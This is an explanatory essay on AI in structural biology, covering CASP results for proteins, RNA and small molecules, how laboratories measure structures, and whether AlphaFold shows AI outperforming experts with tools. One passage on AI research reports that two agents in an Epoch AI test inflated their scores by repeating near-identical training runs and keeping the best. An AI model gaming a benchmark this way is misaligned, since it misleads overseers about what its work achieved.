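At least some language models have learned a great deal about protein sequences. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when Tu shuffled the sequences. Most of the other models, including all those from OpenAI and Google, did almost as badly on the real proteins as on the shuffled ones. The latest Claude models also did well on proteins that first became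 public after their training had ended, so they had learned general patterns and not just memorized sequences.

However, Fable 5.2's closed-book score shows that knowing sequences did not mean it knew their structures. It also seems to have remembered little about the structures of the 2024 targets, although laboratories had published many of them before the test.

The agents in *Dream-Folding-Bench* couldn't use AlphaFold, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an agent could replace the expert who runs AlphaFold. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives some idea from a related task, in which Claude designed *binders*, small new proteins meant to attach to a chosen target. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked. A specialist has typically needed weeks or months for each target.

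Claude did this by running open-source programs for protein design and structure prediction, as Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) explains. It could spend up to $10,000 per target on computing, enough for about 2,500 hours on a high-end graphics processor. In later work, Claude rewrote more than 30 such programs to run about four times faster on average, so the same budget would pay for roughly four times as many attempts.

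Binder design tolerates more failed attempts than predicting complexes at CASP. Many different binders can attach to the same target, and a laboratory can test a batch of designs and keep the ones that work, so a success rate of one in four is good enough. A CASP entrant has to find one particular structure and choose five models to submit before seeing the answer. An agent that ran AlphaFold thousands of times would still have to choose among the results, which most expert groups did badly in 2024.

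## RNA, small molecules and laboratory measurement as further comparisons

AlphaFold 2's wide lead in 2020 was on single proteins, for which a large public archive of structures existed. CASP now also tests predictions of RNA structures and of how small molecules bind to proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicts both, but expert groups beat it on RNA. Scientists who measure structures in the laboratory are even harder to match, because they have data on the specific protein.

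### RNA in the 2022 round

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, A, C, G and U, named after their bases. G pairs with C, and A with U. Where one stretch of the chain can pair with another, the pairs stack into a short helix. The list of these pairs is the RNA's *secondary structure*. The helices then pack together through less regular contacts, which determine the overall shape. As with proteins, correlated mutations in related sequences help to show which parts touch.

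CASP first included RNA in 2022, with 12 targets and 42 groups. *Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15* (Das, Kretsch and colleagues, 2023) describes two teams of assessors who worked independently and used different scores. Both teams ranked AIchemy_RNA2 first and Chen second, followed by RNApolis and GeneSilico. Most groups had tried deep learning, but none of these four used it. The best two servers came eighth and ninth, with less than a third of the total z-score of either of the top two groups.

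The choice of targets helped the experts. Four of the 12 were artificial RNAs designed to fold into particular shapes, such as a bundle of six helices, and an expert could often tell from the sequence what the designer had intended. The best predictions of all four matched the measurements better than the designers' own models did. For the six-helix bundle, AIchemy_RNA2 reached a TM-score of 0.800, compared with 0.623 for the original design; assessors count an RNA's overall fold as correct above 0.45. Human insight clearly mattered here, but experts can't use a designer's intentions to predict the shape of a natural RNA.

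AlphaFold itself had no part in this result, because AlphaFold 2 predicts only proteins.

### AlphaFold 3 against RNA experts in 2024

The 2024 round had 42 targets containing RNA or DNA, and 65 groups took part. Arne Elofsson's laboratory entered the automatic predictions of AlphaFold 3's website. CASP's *RNA Predictions Analysis* gives these totals for the top five groups:

| Place | Entry | Type | Summed z-score |
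|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vfold | expert | 26.4 |
| 2 | GuangzhouRNA-human | expert | 23.1 |
| 3 | KiharaLab | expert | 23.1 |
| 4 | Yang-Server | server | 17.6 |
| 5 | GeneSilico | expert | 17.3 |

*Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve groups did better than the AlphaFold 3 server on single RNA and DNA molecules. Many of the experts had also used AlphaFold 3, and the top groups increasingly ran it to generate varied models, then chose among them by hand. As with protein complexes, the comparison was therefore between AI alone and people using AI along with other tools.

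Elofsson's laboratory also submitted an expert entry, which took sixth place in CASP's table. Elofsson (2025) explains in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that this entry came from the same website, with manual intervention on large targets and those with small molecules. This comparison is a closer test of what an operator adds than the one with Vfold, whose methods differed in many ways. It suggests that the operator helped, though small score differences can move a group several places in the middle of a ranking.

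AlphaFold 3 was weak partly because it does not search for RNA or DNA templates, and it did particularly badly on targets for which a similar structure was already public. It also depended heavily on related sequences, ranking eighth on targets with many of them and 19th on targets with few. For some targets with few related sequences, an expert who read the scientific literature could use larger alignments or experimental data that the standard automatic search missed.

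The experts' own models were mostly poor by the standards of protein prediction. Kretsch and colleagues found acceptable predicted folds for 21 of the 36 single molecules, and 19 of those had a template. When two laboratories measure the same RNA at good resolution, the agreement between their structures typically scores 0.8 to 1.0, so the assessors proposed 0.8 as a reasonable goal. Excluding targets with a near-identical template, only three predictions reached that score. All three were of well-studied RNA enzymes with reasonable templates and thousands of known relatives.

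Groups generally got the secondary structure right but had much more trouble with the contacts that hold the helices together. In one common type of contact, an adenine from one part of the chain docks into the groove of a distant helix. Groups sometimes identified the correct adenine but docked it into the wrong helix, which gives the molecule a different shape.

OLE RNA was an exception, and it shows that prediction without a template is possible. It resembled no known structure, but it had many known relatives, and several groups got its overall fold right. Four other targets allow a rough test of whether more relatives help, because they came from a single RNA family with no known structure. The best model scored 0.376 for the member with the most relatives in the standard search and 0.284 for the member with the fewest. Having more relatives seems to have helped, but neither model had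 the right fold.

The experts also improved little between rounds. Kretsch and colleagues measured how much closer the best prediction came to the target than the best available template did. Excluding the four artificial RNAs of 2022, the experts' average gain rose from 0.027 in earlier blind tests to 0.060 in 2024, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Servers improved more clearly, from 0.067 below the template to 0.022 above it, which narrowed the experts' lead.

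### The Kaggle competition

A 2025 competition on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete on data problems, tested whether software could catch up completely. Lee, He and colleagues (2025), in *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition*, report that more than 1,700 teams took part. The teams submitted programs instead of predictions, and Kaggle ran the programs on hidden targets, so nobody could adjust the prediction for a particular RNA by hand.

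During the first phase, a public leaderboard showed each program's average score, and 11 teams overtook the Vfold experts. That comparison was unfair to Vfold because the teams could keep adjusting their programs to the leaderboard and, for many targets, had nearly an extra year of data on related structures.

The final test therefore used 20 RNAs whose sequences and structures became public only after the teams had submitted their programs. Vfold's experts had made blind predictions for ten of these. The average scores on those ten, by a version of the TM-score that does not require the nucleotide numbering to match, were:

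| Entry | Average score |
|---|---|
| Vfold (experts) | 0.507 |
| john | 0.491 |
| Eigen | 0.425 |
| odat | 0.418 |

These differences were not statistically significant, but with only ten targets the test could have missed a real difference. All three programs did significantly better than AlphaFold 3 over the full set of 20 targets.

The winning program, from the team john, relied mainly on a template search that involved no deep learning. It used a neural network for some targets, but Lee and colleagues later found that its average score over the 20 RNAs would have risen from 0.577 to 0.593 without the network. For one large RNA, the experts overlooked related structures that were already public, and Vfold's model scored only 0.373. Several Kaggle programs found the template automatically and scored above 0.8.

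Lee and colleagues then combined ideas from several teams in a neural network called RNAPro. It averaged 0.640 on the 20 targets, and templates were its most important input. The structures were public by then, so RNAPro still needs a blind test.

### What held deep learning back on RNA

In its call for targets for the 2026 round, CASP concluded that deep learning methods for RNA are "usually no better than classical approaches" and that both fail badly without related known structures. The results of 2024 and 2025 mostly support this. OLE RNA is an exception to the claim about related structures. The Eigen team's program is a partial exception to the claim about deep learning, since it was a retrained copy of AlphaFold 3's design and came close to the experts without using templates.

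A shortage of data is a likely reason. *Accurate RNA 3D structure prediction using a language model-based deep learning approach* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that RNA-only structures made up less than 1% of the roughly 214,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank at the end of 2023. That is at most about 2,100 structures, many of them variants of the same molecules. By comparison, OpenFold's full training set had about 132,000 protein chains.

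In the OpenFold tests, accuracy dropped steeply somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 training chains. The number of RNA structures falls in that range, though proteins and RNA differ too much for the result to apply directly. Abriata and Dal Peraro note that the archive covers RNA poorly and describe the field as stuck in a "pre‐AlphaFold era".

Some newer methods try to get around the shortage. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that a Chinese group had trained its model, structRFM, on about 21 million RNA sequences, each paired with a secondary structure computed by software. The training data therefore contain predicted base pairs but no measured three-dimensional shapes.

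RNAbpFlow, from Virginia Tech, predicts an RNA's three-dimensional structure from its sequence and base pairs alone, without related sequences. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, reports that RNAbpFlow predicted 12 of 14 test RNAs correctly, compared with eight for AlphaFold 3. Methods that use related sequences were still somewhat better on larger and more complex RNAs.

### Small molecules

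Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a particular protein. Predictors at CASP must predict where the molecule sits and what shape it takes, which together make up its *pose*. In 2024 they also had to predict how strongly it binds. A chemist choosing which molecule to make next needs to know both the pose and the binding strength.

CASP introduced small molecules in 2022, mostly natural ones such as the helper molecules that enzymes use. The 2024 targets came almost entirely from drug companies. In *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) assessed 30 groups on 229 poses and 140 binding strengths. Their main score for poses, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the predicted distances between the molecule's atoms and nearby protein atoms with the measured distances.

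The best groups, which based their predictions on known structures with similar molecules, averaged 0.69, while AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.80. This is a clear win over specialists with good software, but they did not have AlphaFold 3, which was not yet available in a form suited to the task. The assessors ran it themselves after the contest. As in 2018 and 2020, the result does not show how well the specialists could have done with AlphaFold.

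The average also covers a narrow range of proteins. One enzyme, autotaxin, supplied 189 of the 229 poses (83%), and laboratories had already published several structures of it. AlphaFold 3's lead may be different for a protein whose binding site nobody has seen. Only one of the five proteins in the contest was of that kind, and it supplied a single pose.

For binding strength, Gilson and colleagues checked whether each group had put the molecules in the right order. They used Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of molecules:

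τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. The best τ in the contest was 0.42, which means that about 71% of pairs were in the right order. Guessing would give 50%. Even a perfect method would fall short of 100%, because the measurements themselves may be off by about a factor of three. The assessors simulated errors of that size 1,000 times and put the highest achievable τ at about 0.73, or roughly 87% of pairs.

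In a second stage, the organisers gave the groups the measured structures and asked them to predict the binding strengths again. The predictions did not improve, so inaccurate poses were probably not the main problem. Gilson and colleagues blame the scoring functions, the formulas that turn a structure into an estimate of strength. They found the results about as accurate as those of earlier contests.

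### RNA and small molecules in the 2026 round

For CASP17, the organisers asked laboratories for RNA and DNA structures unlike any already known, and for proteins with new kinds of small molecule. For the first time, they also asked groups to estimate the accuracy of their own RNA models. These choices made the round a better test of whether the newer networks could predict structures without templates.

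Mao and Yang name no winner for structures of RNA alone or for small molecules. The Nankai and Tianjin team came first for complexes of proteins with nucleic acids, but only among servers, so the result does not show whether software had overtaken the experts.

### How laboratories arrive at a structure

CASP scores predictions against the measured structure, so no prediction can score higher than the measurement. But a measured structure is also a model, which scientists fit to their data, and the three main methods of measurement can introduce errors at different points.

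In *X-ray crystallography*, a laboratory grows a crystal from a great many copies of the protein and shines X-rays through it. The crystal scatters the rays into a pattern of spots. From the spots, software calculates a map of the electron density, which is high where there are atoms:

ρ(x) = (1/V) × Σ<sub>h</sub> |F<sub>h</sub>| cos(2π h·x − φ<sub>h</sub>)

Here ρ(x) is the density at point x, and V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit. Each spot h contributes a wave with height |F<sub>h</sub>| and phase φ<sub>h</sub>, which sets where the wave's crests lie. The brightness of a spot gives the height of its wave, but the detector can't record the phase. Crystallographers often estimate the phases by *molecular replacement*. They place a similar structure in the crystal by computer, calculate the phases it would produce and use these to make a first map. They then adjust the atoms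 to fit the map and recalculate it, usually many times.

In *cryo-electron microscopy*, researchers freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice and take faint pictures of many copies at different angles. Software works out the angles and combines the pictures into a three-dimensional map, and researchers then fit the chain into the map. When the map is blurred, they must rely partly on judgement or on software. Das and colleagues note that in maps of RNA with a resolution worse than about 3 Å, neighbouring bases merge, and their positions in the model can depend heavily on how the laboratory builds it.

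*NMR* works on dissolved protein in a strong magnetic field. Its signals show which hydrogen atoms lie close together, usually within 5 or 6 Å. Scientists work out which atoms each signal belongs to, and software then looks for structures that satisfy all the distances. If the scientists assign signals to the wrong atoms, the structure can be wrong.

### AlphaFold compared with the data

A fairer comparison between AlphaFold and a laboratory uses the experimental data. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) measured how well AlphaFold 2's predictions fitted 102 high-quality crystallographic maps. They had calculated these maps without using the published structures.

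| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Laboratory comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the map | 0.56 | 0.86 (published structures) |
| Median difference in the backbone | 1.0 Å from the published structure | 0.6 Å between two crystal forms of one protein |

Many predictions matched the maps very closely. Others bent the whole protein slightly, set two domains at the wrong angle or misplaced parts of the chain. Even among residues predicted with high confidence (pLDDT above 90), about 10% were more than 2 Å from their position in the published structure, an error that could mislead someone designing a drug.

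The published structures had an advantage because scientists had fitted them to the same X-ray data, but this is the advantage a laboratory has over a predictor. The second row shows that some disagreement is normal, because a protein's shape varies a little from one crystal to another. AlphaFold's typical error was larger than this variation, but not by much.

This is the clearest case of people with tools outperforming AlphaFold on single proteins. They used new information about the particular protein, which takes much longer to obtain than a prediction.

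### Predictions as an aid to measurement

Laboratories can also use AlphaFold's predictions to interpret their data. After the 2020 contest, CASP gave AlphaFold 2's models to laboratories that had been unable to solve the structures of seven targets. Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues (2021) report in *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-electron microscopy structure determination* that the models helped solve four of the seven structures. One was the membrane protein that Andrei Lupas's laboratory had entered as a test. A laboratory also used a model to correct part of a structure it had already solved.

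Molecular replacement can work with an imperfect prediction, but only if it is close enough for the first map to be readable. In 2022, RNA models from three expert groups also met this standard for a crystal of a 30-nucleotide RNA, an easy target with a known relative.

A prediction can also expose a mistake in the laboratory. AlphaFold 2 seemed to have failed on the NMR target T1029 in 2020, but a later reanalysis supported its model. The researchers had used that model as a guide, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence. However, the new structure also had to fit the NMR signals, which did not depend on the model.

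The assessment of the NMR targets describes another case in which the data helped less than expected. CASP gave groups some NMR data for a membrane protein of 238 residues. Some groups that ignored the data made models that fitted it better than those of groups that used it. This shows that extra information can fail to help people whose methods are weaker to begin with. It doesn't show that prediction beat a full laboratory analysis, because the data was limited.

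### Changes in laboratory work

Laboratories still measure proteins. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (2025) cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. AlphaFold may not have caused the whole difference, because productive laboratories may have been quicker to adopt it. Even so, the finding suggests that prediction has not made measurement unnecessary.

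CASP now needs laboratories to measure harder structures. Over its first sixteen rounds, it collected about 1,300 targets, or about 80 per round. As a rule of thumb for 2026, the organisers said that a structure is probably too easy for CASP if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of it. They acknowledged that this narrower focus makes good targets harder to find.

Laboratory measurement matters most where prediction is weakest. Twenty-two laboratories from ten countries supplied the RNA and DNA structures for the 2024 round. *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers* points out that such structures make blind tests possible and add to the data that future prediction programs can learn from.

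## Does AlphaFold show that AI beats people with tools?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will rarely do much better than people who use it. AlphaFold looks like a counterexample, because it outperformed specialists using advanced software on a real scientific task. Whether it is one depends on which tools the people have.

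### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes separate claims about intelligence and performance. On intelligence, they see no useful definition that would make AI "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". They argue that people are special because they can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. For the same reason, they think it makes no sense to place human intelligence on a single scale.

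The claim about performance is easier to test. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will "blow past human performance", as it does in chess, in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. It argues first that the main human weakness in games like chess is speed, and that most real tasks don't need fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. Second, it argues that chance limits how well anyone can do in many other tasks, and that people are already close to that limit.

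They name two such tasks, neither of them in science. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not mention AlphaFold in their argument about human abilities. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, they mention it once, as a breakthrough that a citation-based measure of "disruptive" research misses. They evidently consider it important, but they do not say there whether it is an exception to their claim about human abilities.

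### Two meanings of "people with tools"

"People with tools" can mean people with the tools that existed before a given AI system, or people who also have the system itself. AlphaFold's rivals at CASP in 2018 and 2020 did not have AlphaFold, so those rounds test whether AI can outperform people using earlier tools. Most of the leading groups have used AlphaFold since 2022, so the later rounds test whether AI can outperform people who are using that same AI.

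Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out a well-known classification of AI systems in *Position*, a paper usually called "Levels of AGI". They rate systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults and how wide a range of tasks they cover. An "expert" system does at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults, an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. They class AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, along with the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. They put AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, one level lower, and describe all these placements as approximate. They worked at Google DeepMind, which made both AlphaFold and AlphaGo.

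*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the classification and describes AlphaFold as more accurate than "the most capable scientists". It also points out that computers have long outperformed people at arithmetic, which is a good reason not to read too much into "superhuman". The definition compares a system with skilled adults but doesn't specify whether they can use software. Nobody could work out the positions of thousands of atoms without it, so almost any prediction program would beat an unaided person. AlphaFold's result at CASP is more impressive than the label because its opponents had programs too.

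The word "narrow" also matters, because AI may be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that this mix is likely, so AI does not progress along a single line from weak AI to superintelligence. One can therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that intelligence is not one quantity and still think that AI far outperforms people at particular tasks.

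### The argument from AlphaFold

To count against the claim about performance, the case needs four premises:

1. The experts at CASP had the best tools of their day.
2. AlphaFold beat them by a wide margin.
3. The AI did the work, so the result was not just a win for a better-equipped team.
4. Predicting protein structures is typical enough of scientific work for the result to generalise.

CASP's experts had the best tools an academic laboratory could get, including deep neural networks. They also had the same public data as DeepMind and weeks to work on each protein. DeepMind had more engineers and more computing power, and a conventional team with the same resources might have done better. But no such team existed. Drug companies had the money for one but spent almost nothing on new prediction methods.

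On the hardest targets of 2020, AlphaFold 2 even beat the rest of the field taken together, scoring 18 points above the best of all the other groups' models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and AlphaFold 2 came close to that standard on this one task. The comparison isn't exact, because the other groups were competing and might have made better models if they had pooled their methods.

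AlphaFold's lead depended on the year and the target. AlphaFold 1 was roughly level with the best expert teams over all targets in 2018, and AlphaFold 2's lead was smaller on proteins with close templates. The figures of about 40% accuracy for people and 90% for AlphaFold, sometimes cited in debates about Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, exaggerate the gap, because the best of the other groups' models averaged 66.5 on the hardest targets of 2020. AlphaFold 2 still led in every class of difficulty, so the second premise holds for that year.

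The lead was also brief. David Baker's laboratory nearly caught up in 2021, but it used many of the same ideas, so its result does not show that it could have matched AlphaFold 2 with the older tools.

### Who did the work

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that headlines about AI discoveries may give AI the leading role when it was "one tool among many". The warning could apply to AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind's researchers designed, trained, ran and entered as an expert group. On this view, the 2020 contest was between teams of people who all used AI, and the team with the best AI won.

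People designed AlphaFold 2, but its predictions depended little on human help. The DeepMind team's manual changes added only about one GDT_TS point to its average, and it would still have won easily without them. Outsiders who later ran the program with its standard settings also got good results.

People invented AlphaFold 2, though. It can predict a structure, but it cannot devise a better way to predict structures, which was the job of many of its competitors. The third premise is therefore true of predicting structures but false of inventing methods to predict them. The coding agents that tried CASP targets in late 2026 had to assemble their own methods, and without a template they averaged less than half of AlphaFold 3's score. By then, AI had shown that it could use known methods of structure prediction, but not that it could invent one as good as AlphaFold.

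### Speed and chance

Neither of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting few cases like chess fits AlphaFold well. Speed cannot explain its lead, because the other teams had fast computers and more time than they could make good use of. Yang Zhang's expert entry, for example, gained little from its extra weeks in 2020. The other teams lacked a good enough method. A person with a pencil and unlimited time could do all of AlphaFold's arithmetic, but the same is true of any program. If that were enough to make AlphaFold's advantage one of speed, speed would no longer separate chess from other tasks.

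Chance is a more serious matter, and forecasting shows why. A common measure of a forecast's error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster says p and the true chance is q, the average error is:

error = (p − q)<sup>2</sup> + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can reduce the first term to zero but cannot reduce the second. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecast has an average error of 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an error of 0.22, so even a perfect rival could hardly do better. Narayanan and Kapoor think human forecasters are roughly this close to the lowest possible error.

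However, how much error is unavoidable depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that half of these events have a 95% chance of happening and the other half have a 45% chance. The average is still 70%, but a forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart has an average error of about 0.15, and people who can't tell them apart would attribute the difference to luck.

Protein structure prediction hardly improved for about a decade, but researchers knew that the methods were not near their limit. Separate measurements of the same protein usually agree closely, which shows how accurate a prediction could be, and related sequences held information about contacts that the early methods had failed to extract. Election forecasters have no comparable way to find their limit, so slow progress is weak evidence that they have reached it. AlphaFold is a reason to doubt confident claims that elections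 are unpredictable, though it does not show that they are predictable.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay say that its two predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, are already failing. They point to tests in which language models forecast better than the typical member of the public, and to an experiment in which GPT-4 won most of its debates against people when it had personal information about its opponents. Neither result quite contradicts the predictions. The forecasting prediction was about trained forecasters, and the best of those still beat the models. In the debates, people gave up nothing by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to an earlier study of persuasion, in which the sacrifices were as small as giving a £20 bonus to charity.

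### Whether the task is typical

The fourth premise is the weakest, because structure prediction suited AI unusually well. Laboratories had been adding structures to the Protein Data Bank since the 1970s, and CASP had supplied a fixed score and hidden answers since 1994. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026) argues that the archive and CASP made AlphaFold possible. It says that progress in medicine, by contrast, often depends on new laboratory tests and undiscovered biological markers, which more analysis of existing patient records will not supply. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold 2's development, also credits the archive's "very high-quality gatekeeping and curation", according to the University of Sussex's *The right questions for AI in biological research*.

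Predicting RNA structures is a useful check on this explanation, since the task is much the same but far fewer known structures are available. In 2024, experts still predicted them better than AlphaFold 3 did automatically.

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) expect similar differences between fields. In *AI in Science*, they treat AI as a tool for searching very large sets of combinations, not as a way to automate research completely. They expect it to bring different returns in biology, which has plenty of data, and in physics, where unexplained observations are scarce. In their view, AlphaFold is a strong aid at the design stage of research, while AI's help with choosing questions is subtler.

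Still, the argument doesn't need protein prediction to be typical of all science. Narayanan and Kapoor expect "relatively few" tasks like chess, so a few dozen more cases like AlphaFold would be enough to undermine their prediction. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, suggests one candidate. An AI that predicts a material's properties from its chemical composition could screen millions of possible superconductors, and laboratories could test the most promising. The number of such tasks is unknown and can't be inferred from AlphaFold alone.

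Winning at one task does not by itself transform the field around it. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, a study of AlphaFold 2's effects, finds that the rate at which laboratories determine structures has hardly changed since July 2021, when hundreds of thousands of predicted structures became available. The Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more structures, but both findings can be true if those researchers were a small share of the total or would have been more productive anyway. The lab also found that AlphaFold's users were more likely to submit structures unlike any already known, so prediction may have changed which proteins laboratories measure more than how many.

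### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A newer case comes from mathematics, on a problem with no archive of worked answers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, and they wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein then ran four separate checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files passed with no errors and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

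Mathematicians had worked on this problem for 167 years, in recent decades with powerful computers. A person using AI succeeded where people with older tools had failed, which makes it hard to dismiss AlphaFold's success as a peculiarity of protein data. But Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since student days and steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting. Claude then took the lead, in areas of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered. The proof does not show how far Claude would have got without Alpöge's direction, so the result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of people acting with AI better than AlphaFold's win does.

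A computer can also check whether the proof is correct, just as CASP can check whether a predicted structure is. But that check does not help people understand the proof. Rubinstein's readable account, a working draft of 265 pages, reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Narayanan and Kapoor argued the year before that human understanding is the real goal of pure mathematics. By that standard, the work is unfinished even though the theorem is proved.

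### AI research

AI has done worse at inventing new AI methods, the kind of work that produced AlphaFold. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to devise a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human-invented technique that neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

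Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the technique is useless. CASP's entrants cannot do this, because they don't see the answers until the contest ends.

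The test was hard on the agents in one respect, because Epoch picked a human idea that had worked, and most research ideas don't. It was also a single task, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". The evaluation group METR agrees in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

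Narayanan and Kapoor helped run a more open-ended test, which they summarise in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their research questions, then gave each question to an agent that had six days and a budget of thousands of dollars. Those researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor data. They also left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

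The sample was tiny. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they have a known position in this debate. A reader of the summary added that planning and budgeting depend partly on the software around the model, so some of these failures may be easy to fix.

The four cases differ in how people judge success and in what AI could learn from:

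| Task | Test of success | Examples to learn from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures, 2020 | comparison with a measured structure | a large archive of solved structures | AI far ahead of experts with older tools |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | computer check of every step | existing mathematics, but no earlier proof | a mathematician and AI succeeded |
| New training technique, 2026 | a score, but noisy and slow to obtain | published AI research | at most 15% of the human gain |
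| Open research questions, 2026 | expert judgement | published AI research | experts rejected both papers |

In these four cases, AI did best where there was a reliable check that was hard to fool. A large archive of examples evidently helps but isn't always necessary, and a numerical score alone is not enough. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since the AI systems and the amount of human help also varied. Ordinary office work does fit the pattern, though. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

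Narayanan and Kapoor draw a further conclusion from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half of a project a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If predicting a structure took a tenth of the time needed to develop a drug, making the prediction a hundred times faster would speed up drug development by only 11%. AI can therefore beat every expert at one step without making science much faster, if the other steps still depend on people or experiments.

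### When people can copy the AI

An AI system can hardly beat people who have the same AI, because they can submit its answer and tie. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay object that this makes its claim about intelligence true by construction, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it.

Chess shows that the objection is sound. Even by the essay's account, a person in a human–AI chess team "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". The team still plays as well as the AI, so by this measure AI has not beaten people with AI even at chess, the essay's example of a task where machines are far ahead. The same claim holds for tasks where people are indispensable, so it is little help in judging how much people contribute to a task.

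A better question is whether the person still adds accuracy. People can also reduce it, if they overrule the AI when it was right. The effect on the share of correct answers is:

gain = r × (h − a)

Here r is the share of cases in which the person overrules the AI. Of those cases, h is the share the person gets right and a is the share the AI would have got right. Whether overruling helps depends on which cases the person picks as well as how many of them the person gets right. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 proteins, and an expert overrules it on 20 and gets 12 of those right. If the expert picked the 20 at random, the AI would have been right on about 18 of them, so the team loses about six correct answers. If the 20 included all ten of the AI's mistakes, the AI would have been right on only ten of them, so the team gains two.

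CASP comes close to measuring this gain. In 2024, the researchers in Yang's laboratory did not measurably improve on their own server's predictions for single proteins. For RNA and complexes of several proteins, the best groups did improve on AlphaFold 3's accuracy, but only partly through their own judgement of each case. The programs they built also contributed.

For a time after computers overtook the world chess champion in 1997, a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but that advantage later vanished. In predicting the structures of single proteins, experts using software seem to have lost their advantage over software alone within four years of AlphaFold 2's victory. The same may happen with RNA, since automatic programs have been closing the gap, but only if new data or methods make up for the shortage of known structures.

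Narayanan and Kapoor care about this comparison largely because of safety. They argue that AI will be easier to control if it is never much more capable than the people who use it. AlphaFold suggests that accuracy and control are separate. Specialists add almost nothing to its predictions of single proteins, yet nobody has trouble controlling it, because it only produces a structure and a laboratory can check the result. People who copy an AI's answers get its accuracy, but copying doesn't enable them to notice its mistakes. The COVID-19 models of 2020 showed that even a very accurate prediction can be hard to recognise as accurate without a laboratory measurement.
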